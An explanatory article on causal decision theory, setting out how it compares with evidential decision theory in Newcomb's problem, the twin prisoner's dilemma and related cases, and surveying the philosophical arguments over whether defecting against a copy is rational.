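# Causal decision theory against copies, in coordination, and under threat: where it fails and what has been proposed instead

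## What does causal decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and wants should choose. Causal decision theory (CDT), which most academic decision theorists favour, tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. This is hardly controversial for everyday choices, since people mostly act to bring something about. Problems arise when somebody else can foresee the choice, or when another agent reasons in exactly the same way. An act can then go together with a good result without causing it, and an agent who follows CDT does not count that result in the act's favour.

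The main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), also counts in an act's favor the good outcomes that it indicates but does not cause. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. The two theories are nearly identical in form and differ in one kind of probability they use.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options, and the states are the ways the world might be that could affect the result. An outcome is what the agent gets from one act in one state. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much she wants it.

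The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 10 to her and the effort of studying is worth −2.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Suppose also that she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 50 per cent chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she should study.

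Comparing acts column by column is safe only where the act has no influence on which column is the true one. The student would break this rule if she argued that she should stay in bed because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. The lower row of the table is better by 2 in each column, but her choice shifts the odds between the columns. Much of the dispute over CDT is about what counts as influence.

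### Evidence and intervention

The phrase "the probability of passing if she studies", used in the calculation, has two readings. On the first, it is an ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability that she studies and passes divided by the probability that she studies. This measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state. But one thing can be evidence for another without causing it. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, a second head becomes more likely, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

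The second reading is causal, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a precise way to state it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe CDT in his terms. The agent represents the situation as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. It cuts every arrow leading into the node for its own act, so that the act no longer carries information about its causes. It then sets that node to one of the options, recomputes everything downstream, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Cutting the arrows and setting the node together make up a causal intervention. The agent uses the result to calculate the option's expected utility, does the same for the other options, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

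A woman is unsure how anxious she is and is considering seeing a therapist. Anxious people see therapists more often than calm people do, so if she conditions on making the appointment, she should think she is more likely to be anxious. If she instead intervenes on the appointment, she cuts the arrow from anxiety to appointments in her causal graph. Her estimate of her present anxiety then doesn't change, and only the effects of therapy count for or against going.

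Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the two rules in a form that makes the difference easy to see:

$$\text{EDT:}\quad \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \text{Act}=a,\ \text{Obs}=x\right)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\right)$$

*A* is the set of available acts, and *a* is any one of them. *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value, the same weighted average as in the exam example. "Argmax" means "the *a* for which what follows is largest". Obs = *x* means that the agent has observed *x* by the time she chooses, and the vertical bar means "given". So an agent who follows EDT asks what utility to expect given that she performs *a*. The *do* in the second line is Pearl's intervention operator. An agent who follows CDT asks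 what utility to expect given that an outside intervention sets her act to *a* and cuts it off from its usual causes.

The two formulas give the same number whenever an act correlates with other events only because it causes them, as is presumably true of studying for an exam. The theories can differ only when the act correlates with something valuable that it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

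The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the forecast was one-boxing; otherwise the predictor left it empty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The agent knows all this, and dollars stand in for utility.

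| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT calculates the expected payoff of each act given that she performs it. Given that she takes one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.99, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01, so she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box because its expected payoff is higher.

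An agent who follows CDT evaluates each option as an intervention on her act. The predictor moved earlier, so her choice cannot affect what is in the closed box, and the probability *p* that it is full is the same under both options. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p*. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she does not need to estimate it.

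If she does estimate *p*, she should put it close to zero, because the predictor can follow the argument for taking two boxes as easily as she can and will have left the closed box empty. The typical two-boxer therefore gets $1,000 and the typical one-boxer gets a million. Causal theorists accept these figures but reply that the set-up rewards irrational people. They point out that, whatever is in the closed box, the one-boxer would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

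CDT still recommends taking both boxes if the table's columns are relabeled "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". The new table seems to favor one box, which pays $1,000,000 in the first column, where two boxes pay only $1,000, and the first column is the likely one. But the act causally affects which column is the true one. If the predictor forecast one box, for example, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. The agent therefore has to compute the causal probability of each column separately for each act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia shows that taking both boxes then has the higher expected utility.

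EDT and CDT conflict even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking two is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + $1,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box when *q* is above 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis derived this threshold for these stakes in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979).

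### Dominance and Nash equilibrium

The argument for taking both boxes appeals to dominance. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the other party, here the predictor, has done. The student's excuse for not studying also appealed to dominance, but it failed because studying affects the result. The causal theorist holds that the argument succeeds in Newcomb's problem because the choice of boxes cannot affect a prediction already made.

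The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory, also depends on dominance. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates for her and, since the table is symmetrical, for the column player too. In the CDT formula, let *p* now be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, just as two-boxing is better by a fixed amount in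 Newcomb's problem.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 3 instead of 2. If only one player cooperates, that player could defect and get 1 instead of 0. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer the 2 each they get from mutual cooperation. A game can also have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who need to keep to the same side of the road can both keep left or both keep right.

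In a two-player game, an agent who follows CDT treats the other player's choice as a state of the world that her own act can't affect, and she picks the best reply to what she expects the other player to do. If both players do this and both expect correctly, their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

### Where the theory came from, and who holds it

CDT grew out of dissatisfaction with Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory, the best-known decision theory of the 1960s. Jeffrey's theory uses conditional probabilities and so favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) proposed that an agent ask what would happen if she performed each act. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, objected that Jeffrey's theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Brian Skyrms had published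 his own version of CDT in 1980, and James Joyce gave the theory a more general foundation in 1999.

Versions of causal decision theory use different formulas. In Lewis's version, the agent divides her belief among hypotheses about how things depend causally on her acts. Newcomb's problem has in effect two such hypotheses, "the closed box is full whatever I do" and "it is empty whatever I do", and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under each. Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that, given some technical assumptions, the versions assign every act the same value when there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. They can be treated as one theory for the cases that matter here.

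Soares and Fallenstein, who reject CDT, still call it the modern academic standard. The 2020 PhilPapers survey also suggests that most specialists favour it. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31 per cent towards taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, the split was 73 per cent to 21. That is a small group, and favouring two boxes doesn't necessarily mean favouring CDT, since some evidential theorists argue that their own theory also supports taking both.

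Critics make three objections to CDT. An agent who follows it will defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy of herself, so each copy gets 1 when both could have had 2. Even when copies want exactly the same thing, CDT does not guarantee that they reach the best outcome, because each one only responds to what she expects the others to do, and several sets of expectations may be self-reinforcing. And once somebody has made a credible threat against a CDT agent, she gives in if she expects that to be less bad for her than refusing, so anyone who can foresee this has a reason to threaten her.

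## Why does a causal decision maker defect against its own copy?

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason identically and cannot affect each other. Lewis credits the case to Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, the two agents are identical and deterministic, and each knows this. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. The two are bound to act alike, so neither will get the 3 or the 0, but an agent who follows CDT still defects.

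### The calculation

A causal decision maker starts from a causal graph with nodes for her own act, the copy's act and her utility. An arrow runs from each act to her utility, but no arrow connects the acts. She may add a node for the reasoning that she and the copy share, with an arrow to each act. To evaluate an option, she intervenes on her own act, which cuts the arrow from the shared reasoning to her act and leaves the copy's act unchanged. Her probability *p* that the copy cooperates is therefore the same for both options. Her expected utility is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, as it would be against a stranger, so she defects. She should expect the copy to defect too, since it is doing the same calculation, and each then gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

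The calculation looks strange because it includes the payoff of 3 for defecting alone, which she knows she can't get. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT leaves out a logical connection between the acts, since one of two identical deterministic agents can't cooperate while the other defects. The causal theorist replies that only causal connections should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign of what the twin is doing but doesn't cause the twin to do it.

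### How alike do the players have to be?

People don't meet exact copies of themselves, but CDT and EDT can disagree even when the other player is only roughly similar to the agent. Let *r* be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's, given either choice. Her expected payoff is 2*r* given that she cooperates, and *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 3 = 3 − 2*r* given that she defects. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when *r* is above 3/4.

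| Probability of a match (*r*) | Expected payoff given cooperating | Expected payoff given defecting | Advantage of defecting under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.5 the agent's choice is no evidence about the other player's, and both theories recommend defecting. At 0.9 the theories disagree, and Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate. The likeness may affect what an agent who follows CDT thinks *p* is, but the last column never changes because *p* drops out when she subtracts one option's expected value from the other's.

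The threshold depends on the stakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player receives *m* if the other cooperates and gains an additional *t* by defecting herself. By the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth *r* × *m* and defecting is worth (1 − *r*) × *m* + *t*, so cooperating is worth more when *r* exceeds (1 + *t*/*m*)/2. The payoffs in the table have *m* = 2 and *t* = 1, which gives a threshold of 3/4. If *m* is $1,000,000 and *t* is $1,000, the threshold is 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

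If the chance of a match differs between the two acts, Lewis takes the average. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes a Newcomb problem in which the predictor is right about 20 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. The average is 55 per cent, so EDT still recommends taking one box, which has an expected value of $200,000, against $101,000 for taking both. The agent must give up $1,000 while thinking it 80 per cent likely that she will get nothing. Neal suspects that people would be more willing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with these odds than to take one box.

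### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

The two thresholds agree because, on Lewis's view, a prisoner's dilemma simply is a pair of Newcomb problems, one per prisoner. To show this he gives the prisoners Newcomb's sums of money. Each may take $1,000 or leave it. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner's situation comes down to three facts:

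1. She is offered $1,000, which she can take or leave.
2. She may also get $1,000,000, but nothing she does now can affect whether she gets it.
3. She gets the $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000.

The first two facts also hold in Newcomb's problem, but there the agent gets her million if and only if somebody predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis weakens this condition in stages. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process capable of predicting her choice takes place and the money depends on its outcome. For example, a computer could run the process and trigger the payment.

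Simulation is one such process. To predict whether the agent will take her thousand, someone could put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. It doesn't have to be very accurate, since at these stakes any accuracy above 0.5005 is enough for a conflict. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. When he takes the predictor's place, the condition for getting the million is the same one the prisoners face.

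If Lewis is right, someone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable can't consistently defect against a player who is just as likely to match her choice as the predictor is to foresee it. Lewis himself takes both boxes and defects, however alike the players are. Some people had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything about rational choice, and Lewis answers that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

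### Objections to the identity

Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and others are not. His exceptions include players who are nearly certain to act alike, but for unrelated reasons. Suppose a player is 99 per cent sure that she will defect, because she knows her own habits, and 99 per cent sure that the other player will, because a guard has told her so. She thinks it about 98 per cent likely that their choices will match. But if she cooperated, she would learn something about herself and nothing about him, and she would still expect him to defect. The chance of a match is therefore 99 per cent given that she defects and 1 per cent given that she cooperates. These conditional probabilities average 0.5, and EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

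The example shows that a high chance of acting alike isn't enough to make the two theories conflict. One player's act has to be evidence about the other's. Lewis's threshold already allows for this, because he defines it by conditional probabilities, and he concedes in a note that the theories agree in cases below it. He would still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, since it meets his three conditions, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the name.

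The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a situation can't be both a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem. For one prisoner to stand in for a predictor, he says, the players must be confident that they are near-replicas. They then can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and without those outcomes they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. But Lewis's argument doesn't need near-replicas. With a 90 per cent chance of a match, the players still expect to differ one time in ten, and with a 50.05 per cent chance they expect to differ almost half the time. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis against this objection. Bermúdez's objection is stronger in the case of an exact copy, where two of the four outcomes are impossible. But Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor also has two impossible outcomes, so the two problems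 remain alike even here.

Bermúdez also bases an objection on the distinction between strategic and parametric choice. In a strategic choice, several players each try to do well given what the others are likely to do. In a parametric choice, one agent decides and her surroundings determine everything else. He considers the prisoner's dilemma strategic and Newcomb's problem parametric, because the predictor only forecasts and has no stake in the outcome. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, which leaves open what the prisoners should do and whether CDT and EDT advise them differently. That seems right. The distinction would matter if a prisoner had to work out the other's strategy before choosing, but under CDT defecting is better by a fixed amount whatever the other does. Besides, a predictor can have preferences. Sobel describes versions of Newcomb's problem in which correctly predicted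 two-boxing is an equilibrium, but both parties prefer correctly predicted one-boxing.

Neal draws a different distinction between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Newcomb's predictor examines one particular person, whereas a fellow prisoner is just as good a guide to anyone else of the same type. He therefore compares the ordinary prisoner's dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the prediction isn't tailored to the individual. He still thinks that CDT and EDT conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, and that CDT is right to recommend defecting. His point applies to strangers from the same population, but not to an exact copy, which is a simulation of one particular agent.

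### How common are the conflicts?

Lewis's claim about real life is weaker than his claim about structure. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, points out that the familiar examples, such as trade barriers, price competition and vote trading between legislators, are repeated games, often with the same partner. Cooperating today may cause the partner to cooperate tomorrow, so CDT can give an agent a reason to cooperate. This rules out many of the everyday cases, but it doesn't refute the identity argument, which concerns a single play.

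Neal needs several assumptions to construct a realistic prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Two embezzlers have each authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and on the last morning each can replace the payment she authorized with $1,000 to herself. They are about to flee to different countries, care only about money and need not fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Each knows little about how the other makes decisions but considers herself typical of people in this position, so her own choice is one more piece of evidence about what such people do. Neal calculates that if what she already knows is equivalent to having watched n similar people choose, half of whom cooperated, then under EDT she should cooperate as long as n is below 1,000.

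This result depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose a player knows nothing about how others behave and thinks every proportion of cooperators equally likely. For her, the chance that the other player cooperates is 2/3 given that she cooperates and 1/3 given that she defects. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, she expects 4/3 from cooperating and 5/3 from defecting, so EDT also recommends defecting. Between strangers, then, EDT and CDT disagree much more readily when the gain from defecting is small compared with the value of the other player's cooperation.

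Large elections may be a better everyday example. Neal reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed treats the decision to vote as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. A selfish voter's ballot has almost no chance of changing the result, so under CDT she should stay at home if voting takes noticeable time or effort. But her decision to vote is evidence that like-minded people will vote too, and under EDT that may be a reason to vote.

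### Superrationality

Other writers thought the likeness between players was a reason to cooperate. Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that two partners who are alike in being rational should do so. The best-known early version of the argument is in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his *Scientific American* columns. For one column he invited twenty friends to play a single round. Each was to send him one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the partner got nothing. Each player would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

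Hofstadter argues that if reasoning alone settles what to do, all rational players must reach the same answer. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and since $57 is better than $19, they cooperate. He thinks this holds even for a player who has the others' answers in front of her in sealed envelopes. Letting the players randomize doesn't change the conclusion. If two players each cooperate with probability *x*, each expects 1 + 3*x* − *x*² dollars, which is highest at *x* = 1.

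The argument assumes that the players are in symmetrical positions and choose by reason alone. It also assumes that each player expects the others to be rational, expects them to expect the same of everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter calls such players superrational. He agrees that anyone who regards her decision as independent of the others' should defect.

A causal theorist can accept that all the players will reason their way to the same answer and still hold that the answer is D. Hofstadter concludes that it is C by comparing the outcome where everyone chooses C with the one where everyone chooses D, as if one player were choosing for everybody. CDT rules out that comparison because a player's choice affects only her own letter.

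Hofstadter's friends didn't behave as he had hoped. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Of the six cooperators, one had flipped a coin and another just didn't want to go on record as a defector. Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time. Taking himself to be typical, he expected six or seven cooperators, calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He used his similarity to the others to estimate what they would do, but treated that estimate as fixed when he made his own choice. Hofstadter objects that the others could all make the same calculation, leaving no cooperators to profit from.

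## Is defecting against a copy a mistake?

Copies who cooperate do better than copies who defect, and one-boxers typically end up richer than two-boxers. Critics of CDT often take this as proof that defecting and taking both boxes are mistakes. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer who claims to be the rational one.

### The argument from results

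Applied to copies, the argument has four premises:

1. Agents who cooperate with their copies end up with more than agents who defect against theirs.
2. Both kinds of agent know this before they choose, so neither can blame bad information.
3. Both face the same problem, with the same rules and the same table of payoffs.
4. If one way of choosing foreseeably leaves agents better off than another in the same problem, it is the more rational way to choose.

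On this argument, an agent should cooperate with her copy. The argument is appealing partly because it depends only on winnings, not on whether the probabilities in a decision should be causal or evidential. Occasional wrong predictions don't weaken it, as long as one-boxers still win more on average than two-boxers.

Causal theorists object that agents with the same payoff table can still have different options, because the copy or the predictor determines which column each agent is in.

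| Agent | Payoffs open to her | What she gets | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, as her copy does | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Defects, as her copy does | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes one box, as the predictor foresaw | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

On this view, the richer agents had better options but chose worse among them. Lewis made this reply in a 1981 paper named after the argument. He says two-boxers never turned down a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. Joyce, in his 1999 book, imagines a conversation between Rachel, who took the thousand, and Irene, who left it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be in Irene's place, but she envies Irene's options and doesn't think Irene chose well among them. Gibbard and Harper conclude that if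 someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects CDT but thinks this reply is quite strong. He gives the example of somebody who will pay a fortune to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. It may be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief is still false.

Causal theorists can also accuse the one-boxer of ignoring advice she knows she would get. Neal describes a version in which a friend stands behind the boxes and sees into the closed one. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the agent knows he would tell her to take both, whatever he sees. A friend watching the copy's room would likewise tell her to defect, whichever button the copy had pressed.

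The reply still holds when the prediction is certain to be right, according to Sobel, whose answer is given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand, but Sobel argues that a one-boxer, though certain to get her million, would still have done better by taking both boxes. The causal theorist's case for defecting against an exact copy therefore doesn't depend on any chance that the copy will choose differently.

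The reply is less convincing once one asks why the options differ. An heir who throws away $1,000 of a million-dollar inheritance is richer than someone who inherits $1,000 and keeps it, but that doesn't make throwing money away wise. The heir's inheritance didn't depend on whether he would throw some of it away, whereas the one-boxer got her better options because she was going to leave the thousand, and the cooperator has a cooperating partner because they reason alike.

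Causal theorists can grant this and say that a disposition to take one box is worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating that disposition. Someone who hasn't prepared may have made a mistake, but taking both boxes is still rational in her current circumstances.

### Is the problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some problems do reward bad decision theories. They invent a terrible one, "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor paid them and punished everyone else. Their wealth would not be evidence for the theory, and a causal theorist may say the same about the money one-boxers win.

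But the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them only for what they will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A mind reader sets an unfair problem if he pays only followers of EDT, or pays people now for what they would do in some other problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard and that poor results in it count against a theory.

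Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair game is flawed. Suppose somebody has a copy of an agent named Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do in the game, so the game counts as fair. Yet Fiona always loses, and agents who follow other theories may win. Intuitively, the game is unfair to her, and her result should be compared with how another agent, Carl, does in a game that punishes whoever acts like Carl. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to construct such counterparts in a principled way, or whether every game has one.

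Even a perfect definition of a fair problem wouldn't refute causal theorists, because their main point is that rich and poor agents had different options, and that can be true in a fair problem. The definition does rule out the quick dismissal of Newcomb's problem as rigged against CDT in particular. Whether a given version meets the definition depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who accurately models the agent's reasoning is in some sense responding to her choice, while one who goes by her age and education is paying her for belonging to a group.

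### Copies that cannot differ

Cases with copies have no predictor that could be accused of rewarding irrationality. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like an enormous mirror. He pushes against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure in front of him is his double, who does everything he does. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, a second bird dies on the other side.

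Leslie agrees that he throws only one stone and doesn't cause his double to throw the other. But by throwing his own, he can make certain that the double throws the other. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is "just as good as true causation" for getting things done.

Leslie then sits opposite a computer replica of himself, which copies his movements as closely as a mirror would. Each can press a button to confess or a button to keep quiet. If both keep quiet, Leslie gets a million minutes of freedom, and if both confess, he gets a thousand. If only he confesses, he gets a million and a thousand, and if only the replica does, he gets none. He tests the replica by waving his arms and biting his tongue, and then thinks it would be absurd to confess. He would also keep quiet if random faults made the replica only 92 per cent reliable.

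To explain what is wrong with the dominance argument, he replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to copy his choice. The four outcomes and their payoffs are unchanged, so confessing still looks better in each column, yet it would clearly be foolish. A causal theorist agrees about the actor, because the button one party presses influences what the other presses. If the actor succeeds 92 per cent of the time, the causal calculation gives 920,000 minutes for keeping quiet and 81,000 for confessing. The example shows that dominance is unreliable where there is influence, as causal theorists have always said, but not that a guarantee of matching choices should count for as much without it.

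Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Somebody copies it perfectly, moves the copy far away and puts both in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Each system can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. No signal could travel between them in time to affect either choice, yet whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Even if someone offered the system ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to defect here. In his view, the system in effect controls what its copy does, so it should send the million and thereby get a million itself.

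He also objects to the numbers that CDT uses. Suppose the system is 99 per cent sure that its copy will defect. The causal calculation then values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But the system knows that if it cooperates, it will get $1 million, not $10,000. He asks why it should choose by comparing payoffs that it doesn't expect.

A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 is an average over two hypotheses about what the copy does, not a forecast of what happens when the system cooperates, and that defecting brings in $1,000 more under both hypotheses. Carlsmith rules out the mixed outcomes because the program makes them impossible. But the program also determines which button both systems will press, so one of his two remaining outcomes is impossible as well. Anyone who deliberates in a deterministic world has to consider acts that she is not going to perform. The disagreement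 is over what to hold fixed while considering them. The causal theorist holds the copy's act fixed, which allows the two systems to act differently, while Carlsmith holds the match between their acts fixed, so the copy's act varies with the system's own.

Logic alone doesn't settle which is right, but these cases make defecting hard to accept. They also make the appeal to better and worse options seem odd, since a defector has poor options only because her copy defected, and the copy did so by the same reasoning that the causal theorist calls rational.

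### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Neal thinks fantastic cases mislead people, and he defends CDT by starting with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a taste for it and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees with CDT that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Neal then changes the example so that everyone has the same beliefs and the same desire to smoke, and the lesion leads people to smoke by making them adopt a decision rule that recommends it. Smokers still die more often, but a dying smoker who is asked why he isn't healthy if he's so clever can still answer that he has the lesion through no fault of his own.

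In the impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. Suppose the participants know that either 80 or 20 per cent of people take one box, and they consider each equally likely. The predictor knows which it is, and fills every closed box if most people take one box but otherwise leaves them all empty. A participant who thinks she is typical will be 80 per cent confident that most people choose as she does. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000.

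In any one game, either everyone's closed box holds $1 million or no one's does, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Across many games, the average one-boxer is richer, but only because most one-boxers are in games where the boxes are full. This is a good counterexample to the argument from results, at least where that argument relies on averages, because a one-boxer has reason to expect to be rich but would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

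The last step is Newcomb's problem itself, with a predictor who sorts people into categories. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, but participants don't know which of these matter. Within each category, one-boxers and two-boxers are equally likely to find the closed box full, so the two-boxers average $1,000 more. Neal argues that a participant who knew all the causal links between her choice and the prediction should take both boxes, whatever those links were, and so she should also take both without knowing them.

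Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects that last inference, which John Pollock had used in a similar argument. The participant's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns the causes. Ahmed therefore sees nothing wrong with choosing differently before and after she learns them, and he thinks that ruling this out begs the question against EDT. He is right that the inference won't persuade a committed evidentialist. But it may persuade someone who takes one box mainly because one-boxers are rich, since it explains their riches without treating their choice as the cause.

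Neal's argument is weaker when applied to an exact copy. In the town, people in the same category make different choices, so one can compare them. Deterministic copies in identical circumstances always make the same choice, so there is no group in which the agent's choice varies while the copy's stays fixed.

Neal treats nearly perfect prediction separately. He thinks a predictor could predict people that accurately only by simulating their thoughts in detail, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and, either way, wants the real participant to get the money. Taking one box rather than both then has an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ ×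 $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

This doesn't apply to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Both twins are real players, and one who wants only her own payoff gains by defecting, whichever twin she is. Neal mentions that an AI running on an ordinary digital computer could be duplicated exactly, along with its surroundings. But he sets the case aside, saying that the right choice for such a system may not be the right choice for a human.

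### Which theory earns more?

Some philosophers prefer to judge decision theories by their results instead of arguing over single choices. Preston Greene calls this a "success-first" approach and thinks decision theorists should compare theories somewhat as they would run an experiment. This requires them to say exactly what they are comparing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that both sides declare their own theory right about Newcomb's problem without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

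Sjölander treats the theory that agents follow as a variable in a causal model. A legislator could change this variable for everybody, through education for instance. The better theory is the one that would give the population the higher average payoff. If the agents' models of the world are correct and a theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, however, a theory may also affect payoffs through the prediction.

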